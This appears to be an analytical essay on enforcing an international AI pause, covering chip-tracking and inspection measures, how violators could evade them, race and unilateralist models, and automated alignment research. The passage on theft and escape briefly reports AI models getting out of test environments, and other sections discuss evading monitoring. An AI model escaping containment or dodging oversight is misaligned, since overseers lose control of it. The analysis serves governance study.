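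Parker's death helped persuade the remaining laboratories to give up their stocks. By 1984 only two official repositories were left, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia. Scientists may work with live variola only at the CDC and Vector. WHO inspects both sites for safety, and a WHO committee has reviewed their research proposals since 1999. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

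Research at the repositories has contributed to better diagnostic tests, newer vaccines and two antiviral drugs, which the United States approved in 2018 and 2021. Two sites could manage this work because the committee approves only a limited programme and no epidemic makes it urgent. Nobody can test the drugs on smallpox patients, so regulators had to rely largely on tests in animals infected with related viruses. It is therefore uncertain how well the drugs would work in an outbreak.

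WHO's members intended the smallpox repositories to be temporary. They first planned to destroy both stocks by the end of 1993, then postponed this to 1995 and again to June 1999. In 1999 they allowed research to continue until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they extended it again without setting a new date. Supporters of destruction argue that scientists already know the virus's genome and that any stock could leak. The United States and Russia want to keep their stocks in case somebody else has a secret one. WHO cannot force either country to comply, so in practice the two governments decide how long they keep the virus.

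Splitting the smallpox virus between two rivals did not create much trust either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later said that the Soviet Union had turned smallpox into a weapon and could make it by the tonne. If he was right, it did so while it was one of the two authorised holders. WHO's arrangement covered the official stock and gave inspectors no access to military laboratories.

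The official count of stocks was wrong in the United States too. In July 2014 workers clearing a storage room on NIH's campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in two of them and destroyed all six in February 2015. Nobody seems to have hidden the vials, which stayed in storage after the people who knew about them were gone. Forgotten copies of an AI model would be harder to track down, because people can copy and store the weights without special equipment.

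Confining variola to two sites also works only while nobody else can make it. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from commercially supplied DNA for about $100,000. The variola genome has been public since the 1990s, so a skilled team could probably recreate it too, although many DNA suppliers screen their orders. This weakness became apparent nearly 40 years after smallpox was eradicated. An AI monopoly would face the same weakness much sooner if training kept getting cheaper at its recent pace.

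## Telling permitted research from forbidden research

A research monopoly makes the central rule of a pause easy to apply. If only one site may train large models, an inspector who finds a large training run anywhere else has found a violation, whatever the run is for. The American consultants of 1946 wanted the same advantage when they proposed that only their Authority could mine uranium. If five sites have permission, an inspector who finds a large run at one of them must still check that it matches what the managers declared and that the rules allow it. This can be hard to settle even with full access to the code, for example, when an interpretability method might also make training more efficient.

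*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. To check declared computing, inspectors confirm that developers trained their models as they claim and that the models pass any required tests. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors have to account for all the chips in known data centres and look for hidden ones. If one body has a monopoly on restricted research, inspectors need to check that research at only one site. The monopoly hardly shortens the search, because hidden chips could be in any country and companies would still need large data centres to run existing models. The owners could also use those data centres for training unless governments replaced the chips with inference-only ones.

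### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft treaty would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Countries would have 120 days to move their chips there. The limit is a compromise, because a higher one would leave more computing unmonitored, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete training runs of 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for the first two, assuming the chips run at half their theoretical speed. The times for 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's proposal, come from extending the same calculation. The last column gives the date by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

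| H100 chips in the cluster | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| **10,000** | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years | Day 1 |
| **1,000** | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| **100** | 28 hours | 4 months | 320 years | Day 100 |
| **16** | 1 week | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

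The largest clusters are easy to spot because they need so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and satellites can see the substations and transmission lines that supply them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000. Public maps are less complete. The research group Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warned that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. At the same power per chip, one site just under 100 megawatts could hold more than 70,000 H100s.

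Governments have better sources than Epoch AI, including sales records and informers, but a government could also be hiding the chips itself. It could generate its own electricity, and it would need less over time for the same work, because the computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, it would need about a quarter as much. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centers on the seabed, although it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train a frontier model. Sales records can also miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

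The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any country. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Challenge inspections would therefore be least dependable in the two countries most able to build a secret data centre, though a refusal would alarm the other side, which could still rely on its own spies and satellites.

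### Monitoring how people use the chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from inference. With current methods, the chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished model, so inspectors could restrict the network links between chips. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch the chips off.

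Commercial data centres would need continuous monitoring even under a monopoly, because one with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites continuously, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These tools can show that somebody has opened a container, but a camera cannot show what a rack of chips is computing.

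Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence work and interviews with staff. Governments could start these last three with little preparation, but violators could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers improve them considerably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites expert estimates for that work ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even a perfect device would reveal nothing about data centres that lack it, a limitation that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges.

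The number of authorised sites makes the most difference here. At an ordinary data centre, inspectors only need to know whether anyone is training a large model. At an authorised site, someone will be training one, so inspectors have to read the code and data to find out whether the research is permitted. Five such sites would need five teams able to do this. Each site would also have the chips, staff and equipment for a forbidden experiment, which its managers could hide among the permitted ones.

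This is an argument for few sites, not necessarily for one organisation. If several research teams shared a single authorised site, inspectors would have only one place to examine closely, and no team would need exclusive research rights. The inspectors would still have more to understand than at a single laboratory, because the teams' work would vary more.

### Research that needs few chips

Some research that would undermine a pause needs little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them under a cap of eight H100s, which is half the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors who watched only chips would miss much of this work.

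The MIRI draft therefore also relies on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to being restricted. Countries would offer whistleblowers asylum and could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. If inspectors found a technique in a medium-sized training run that was not on the approved list, this would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, even if the inspectors never found the laboratory.

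Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, based partly on the contributors listed for well-known models. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model if they were given a huge computing budget. Foreign intelligence services might notice if several members of such a small group disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

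But these estimates cover only the people who build today's kind of model. Someone outside that group could discover a different approach, and the wider field is large, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences. Interviews would also reveal less as AI took over more of the research, and METR's finding about Anthropic's models suggests that this takeover has begun.

The surveillance would itself be a burden on researchers. A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would provide for monitoring their whereabouts as well as their jobs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the tracking of key researchers as technically ready, but people who have broken no law would have good reason to object.

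Authorising a single body would make forbidden research a little easier to identify, because anyone doing restricted research elsewhere would be breaking the rules. However, the body's staff would learn new methods and could take that knowledge with them when they left. Authorising several laboratories would give more people this knowledge, while a ban without exceptions would leave no lawful way to acquire it.

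### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that takes C₀ FLOP to train today will take C₀ / rᵗ after t years. The time it takes for the requirement to fall from C₀ to a lower amount C₁ is therefore

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r).

For a fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, the ratio C₀ / C₁ is 100. The fall takes about 4.2 years if the requirement drops threefold each year and about 2.6 years if it drops sixfold. After that, anyone could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in a week on 16 H100s, without reporting it. The treaty's agency could lower the limits at the same pace, but after three years of threefold progress the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip, so governments would have to monitor people who owned a single H100.

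Scher and colleagues do not consider models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous at present. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 6.3 years. If it fell sixfold each year, it would reach the limit in about 3.9 years. Nobody knows the starting figure, so these times only illustrate the calculation and are not forecasts.

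The rate is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 13 months. Researchers often have to infer the rate from newer models that match older ones with less compute, and the results vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much ability improved each year at a fixed amount of compute, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

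All these figures come from a period without restrictions, when thousands of people were looking for improvements and the compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this growth caused much of the measured progress. The switch from an older network design to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so a cap on their size would itself slow progress.

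Developers could have made many of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list with a few chips, though those were not necessarily the ones that saved the most compute. A ban on research would reach the work that a compute threshold misses, by ending its funding and publication and leaving fewer people to look for improvements. If a ban slowed yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 11 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of 4.2. Nobody has tested how much a ban would achieve, and secret work or research by AI systems could weaken it.

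An authorised body complicates this, because it would keep making discoveries while everyone else stopped. If it found a method that cut the compute needed by 90% and the method leaked, outsiders would immediately gain about two years of progress, assuming efficiency triples each year. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that governments can use compute to enforce exclusive rights only while it remains a good guide to an AI system's ability.

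### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to build forbidden AI once it decided to break the agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea and aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. That margin gives other countries time to notice a violation, agree on a response and act.

For AI, breakout time could be much shorter. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, or sooner if it connected several data centres. Destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but people could no longer use existing AI. Their draft instead gathers the chips in known places, where other countries could disable them, and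 allows limits on the production of new ones.

A monopoly would not lengthen breakout time much, because commercial data centres would keep their chips. It could even shorten it for anyone who obtained the authorised body's latest model, including the country that hosted the laboratory. Authorising several laboratories would give more countries this head start, although each would have a smaller lead over the others. If no laboratory were authorised, every violator would have to start from models that existed before the pause.

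### Theft and escape

A thief who steals a finished model avoids the hardest part of building one. According to Barnett's 2026 paper, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a stolen model of that size could just about run on a cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A single theft from an authorised body could therefore undermine the pause everywhere, and no one could later prove that the thief had deleted every copy.

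If all the research happens at one site, guards and security experts can be concentrated there. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers what a single national project would have to protect, including its buildings, hardware and software suppliers, energy supply and staff. Each additional site would have to protect these too. If five laboratories each had a 2% yearly risk of a serious leak, as in the earlier example, a single laboratory would be safer than the five together as long as its yearly risk stayed below about 10%, even if it attracted far more spies.

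This comparison leaves out how much each thief would get. Unless managers kept the projects apart, a spy in the only laboratory could reach every secret there, whereas a spy in one of five might take only that laboratory's work. But if all five laboratories used the same chips and software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them.

A fire or sabotage at a single authorised site would halt all restricted research, while a network could continue at its other sites. To recover quickly from the loss of a site, the laboratories would need copies of each other's models, but each copy would give thieves another target. They could reduce this risk by sharing their results and experimental methods and keeping the weights of the most powerful model in one place.

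A model could also escape without anyone stealing it. In 2026, models got out of their test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. One isolated site has fewer routes out than several, but if its model escaped, nobody elsewhere would have worked with anything as capable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. Each country's guards could watch the others', which would make it harder to remove a model secretly, but all of them would learn the building's weak points.

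## Racing and mistaken decisions to proceed

An authorised body can cause a catastrophe even if nobody steals its models or hides a data centre. Competition may push it to neglect safety, or its staff may mistake a dangerous experiment for a safe one. Both dangers seem to grow with the number of developers, which is the main theoretical argument for having only a few.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Besides n, the model has four variables:

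- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's level is random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
- The maximum, µ, sets the importance of skill. If µ is high, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Each team chooses its own level.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

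Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest c − s, where c is its capability and s is its level of precaution. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it seε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

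s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. A larger n lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making victory dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows everyone's |
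|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of each other's capabilities all raise the risk. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second-place team. It sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions.

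More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The model also makes a monopoly look safer than it may be. In the model, rivals are the only reason to cut precautions, and a team that takes every precaution cannot cause a disaster. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, as MIRI's researchers believe, a sole developer's caution helps only if it leads them to wait.

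### Slowing a race without a monopoly

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. With N laboratories, each will accept another month's delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

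N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving a month early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule on research speed, a reduction of r is enough. For three laboratories, Gan's figures make the first hurdle 8.3% a month and the second 0.25%.

With these figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53% for two racing laboratories, 75% for three and 81% for four or five. A common rule lowers it to 6% and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and adjusted κ until three laboratories raced at the assumed speed, so the numbers illustrate incentives and are not predictions. The 6% is the same for any number of laboratories only because Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among them. In practice, five sites running frontier experiments could be more dangerous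 than one, even at the same pace.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect, because the laboratories respond by racing harder. If all three had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

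Publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule in this model, since nobody could get ahead. A network of authorised laboratories could share findings only among its members to avoid helping outsiders, but a member that kept some work private would have a reason to race again. Sharing may also have a drawback, because Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that premature release of AI products became more likely as companies' technologies grew more alike.

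Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree that having more firms increases the danger, because competition moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. But merging firms is only one of the remedies the paper considers, along with limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer.

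Two rivals may hold back without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities become dangerous only when they get ahead of safety knowledge, which grows at a steady rate. If the danger is slight, the firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and if it is severe, only restraint can. The model assumes that the firms judge the danger correctly, but real developers disagree widely about it.

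In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest systems, because a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The earlier, seemingly contrary finding that knowledge is dangerous comes from the 2013 model, in which teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. A pause with inspectors is more like the newer model, though inspections could still backfire in some cases. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while discovering a narrow gap could encourage them to cut corners.

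### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also make a terrible mistake without wanting to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any of them can act alone, the one most optimistic about acting decides for the rest. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

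Suppose that n bodies each estimate the value of a research step, and that each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is in fact dangerous, a body approves it only when its error is large and favourable, which happens with probability p. All n bodies judge correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one mistaken decision to proceed is 5% with one body, 23% with five and 40% with ten. The chance rises even if no body is careless or biased. It also rises with the number of decisions. A single body that considered ten dangerous steps, with an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, would also have a 40% chance of taking at least one.

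In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist can put forward a doubtful drug because later trials will catch most dangers, and countries negotiate before they take actions that affect everyone. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

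Another objection, made in the forum reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that much of history's progress came from people who acted against the majority. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have refused. They concede that more conformity might not have improved the past, but suspect that people remember the successes of such actions better than the failures. Past experience is also a weak guide where a single failure could be permanent.

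### Joint decisions and their cost

A monopoly lifts the curse because only one body can act. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar rule in which the tallest member of a group decides. It works, but it gives no protection against that person's own errors. A majority vote does. If three of five bodies must approve a step, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one, the chance that it goes ahead is

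10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

This is about 40 times safer than leaving the decision to one body. It is therefore an argument for requiring several deciders to agree, however many laboratories there are. Five governments could vote on the experiments of one laboratory or of five.

A stricter rule stops more of the dangerous steps but also more of the useful ones. The next table assumes that each body also has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a safe step.

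| Rule | Dangerous step goes ahead | Safe step does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one of five may act** | 23% | 0.03% |
| **One body decides** | 5% | 20% |
| **Three of five must agree** | 0.12% | 6% |
| **Four of five must agree** | 0.003% | 26% |
| **All five must agree** | 0.00003% | 67% |

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single decider, but requiring unanimity would block two thirds of the safe experiments. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member decides, and they cite the United Nations Security Council as an example. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China can veto an exemption. With the same error rates, the two together would wrongly approve 0.25% of dangerous runs and refuse 36% of safe ones. They might refuse more for reasons unrelated to safety.

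All these figures assume that the bodies make their mistakes independently. If there were instead a 2% chance that a flaw in a shared test misled all five, and each body's total chance of error was still 5% once separate errors were included, the chance that three of five would approve a dangerous step would be about 2%, or 17 times the earlier figure. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 5% under every rule. AI developers use similar methods and rely heavily on METR for outside evaluation, so some of their errors will probably coincide. Separate tests by people using different methods would improve safety more than extra votes based on the same report.

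A vote also offers no protection if the losers can go ahead anyway, so inspectors or technical locks would have to enforce it. MacAskill proposes one such lock, which would divide the key to a model among several countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who gave up the ability because they thought the project unwise. In a pause, a vote among authorised laboratories would lean towards proceeding because it would leave out every country that had stopped its own research.

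### A monopoly that leaves out a major power

Exclusive research rights reduce the number of developers only among countries that accept them. MacAskill's project would begin without China, which might respond by speeding up its own project. In the race model, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, five laboratories with an enmity of 0.2 take full precautions, while two with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster. Merging five fairly friendly laboratories could therefore increase the risk of disaster if the merger created one bitter rival.

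*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that a state that is behind avoids risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. China is very capable, so this finding is reassuring only if the rivalry stays moderate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development in a game of at least five rounds. Governments have advisers and far more at stake than these players, but according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might also accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

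In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four scenarios on four risks. The scenarios included a national monopoly of this sort and a coordinated halt. One of the risks was lock-in, in which harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
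| **Off Switch and Halt** | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | The US government takes charge of AI development and races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Countries deter each other's advanced projects by threatening to wreck them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

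By these ratings, the national project is better than lightly regulated companies only at preventing misuse, because fewer people have access to the technology. The risk of losing control stays high because the government is racing too. Barnett and Scher think China might join the race or threaten sabotage, and that haste would leave little time to notice problems.

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the comparison is somewhat uneven. The national project races by definition, so its ratings are weak evidence about a national monopoly that chose to go slowly. The halt also assumes that the great powers have already agreed, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. They see one advantage in centralising first, because a government that wanted to stop would have fewer developers to coordinate. But MIRI's *Summary* of the work warns that lock-in is a greater danger if a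 halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead. Barnett and Scher would put the agreement first, and think an international project like CERN might later resume development cautiously.

A monopoly can be in a hurry even without an outside rival. Its sponsors may want medical discoveries or profits, and its own scientists may compete, as the supporters of a second American weapons laboratory did in 1952. In Gan's model, a single authority that set the pace for the whole industry could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6% if it took 69 months. If its sponsors would tolerate a delay of no more than a year, the lowest it could reach would be 47%.

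## How fast safety research advances under one laboratory or many

The value of a pause depends partly on how much safety researchers learn before it ends. A single laboratory could use all the permitted computing power on one training run, while several would have to divide it. The illustrative run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes five months on 100,000 chips. If five laboratories had 20,000 chips each, each would need 25 months to complete the same run. If a safety problem appeared only in models of that size, the single laboratory would discover it 20 months sooner.

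A monopoly also can't lose customers to competitors while it studies a problem. If its researchers found a dangerous result, such as a much cheaper way to train models, they could share it with colleagues without letting it leave the organisation. MAGIC's separate compartments would reduce this advantage, and Hausenloy and colleagues themselves expect that a variety of groups would make faster progress.

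### Five approaches under one leadership

Suppose there are five approaches to a safety problem, and each has a 10% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

One laboratory can try all five approaches. The Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, because nobody knew which would work in time. But if the same leaders choose all five approaches, they may base them all on one mistaken assumption, for example that people can learn to read a network's inner workings well enough to detect deception. In the table, all five approaches fail if the assumption is wrong, although each still has a 10% chance of success overall.

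| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Each approach's chance if the assumption is right | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 41% |
| **50%** | 20% | 34% |
| **80%** | 50% | 19% |
| **90%** | 100% | 10% |

In the 50% case, a single laboratory could make up the loss if its pooled resources raised each approach's overall chance of success from 10% to about 14.5%. In the 80% case, better resources could not make up the loss, because the chance that any approach succeeded could not exceed 20%. Separate laboratories avoid this problem only if they make different assumptions. Their scientists may share assumptions because they studied at the same universities and read the same papers. Five laboratories that all chose the most popular approach might do no better than one.

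### Evidence from genomes and research teams

The sequencing of the human genome is a case of parallel research. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. Its laboratories, eventually about 20 in six countries, divided the genome into large mapped pieces and sequenced each one. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would finish within three years by breaking up the whole genome at once and using computers to put the fragments in order. The public project brought its schedule forward, and the two announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project completed its sequence in 2003, two years earlier than it had originally planned.

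Competition probably sped up the sequencing of the human genome, although sequencing machines also improved during those years. Celera and the public project were not fully independent, because Celera used data that the public project released every day. The public project was also a network of laboratories with common rules, so its success is not evidence that a single institution works better. *Science big and small* (Poo, 2020) lists conditions for successful big projects, including clear, realistic goals and a field that is ready for them. Genome sequencing met these conditions, but safety researchers do not agree on what a finished solution would look like.

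Studies of team size offer broader evidence, but they conflict. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each work with a disruption index,

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later works that cite only this work, B is the number that cite it along with at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite only its sources. A high score means that later researchers no longer needed the older work. As teams grew from one person to fifty, papers became 70% less disruptive, patents 30% and software 50%. About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared scientists with themselves in teams of different sizes and allowed for the subject of the work.

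However, a long list of references lowers the score by itself. Suppose a paper has F = 10, B = 5 and R = 5, which gives a score of 0.25. If it had cited one more source, and four of the ten F papers and 20 other papers also cited that source, the score would be (6 − 9) / 40, or about −0.08, for the same discovery. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found that larger teams cite more sources. When references were randomly deleted until teams of all sizes had similar numbers, the trend reversed and larger teams scored higher.

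Huang and Xie then compared each paper with one source at a time and averaged the results. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranked papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning work, above ordinary papers 94–98% of the time, compared with 26–79% for the old index. This makes the newer result more convincing for scientific papers, but the result does not cover patents or software, and Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people to a team causes better work.

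Team size is also weak evidence about how many laboratories to authorise, since one laboratory can contain many small teams. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* is more relevant. In it, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims about 51,292 interactions between drugs and genes against a large set of automated experiments. Claims from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods were replicated less often than claims from more independent groups. AI safety may differ from drug research, but the finding supports having results replicated by people who did not produce them.

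Researchers who check a result should use different methods, since a flaw in a shared test would mislead them all. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a mathematical model of science to show that repeated confirmation does not guarantee that scientists reach the truth.

### Automated safety research

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents shared a survey of earlier research and a forum for their findings. An agent proposed a training method, a monitor checked its code, and the agent trained a small open model on one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate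 program scored the result on several tests and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had not seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

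Most of this work could continue during a pause without an authorised body. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-minute run takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Running all 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what MIRI's draft treaty allows in a single unreported run. Anthropic has published its tools, so a university with access to a strong commercial model could do similar experiments. But under the hardwired pause, even these small training runs would eventually have to move to a scientific preserve.

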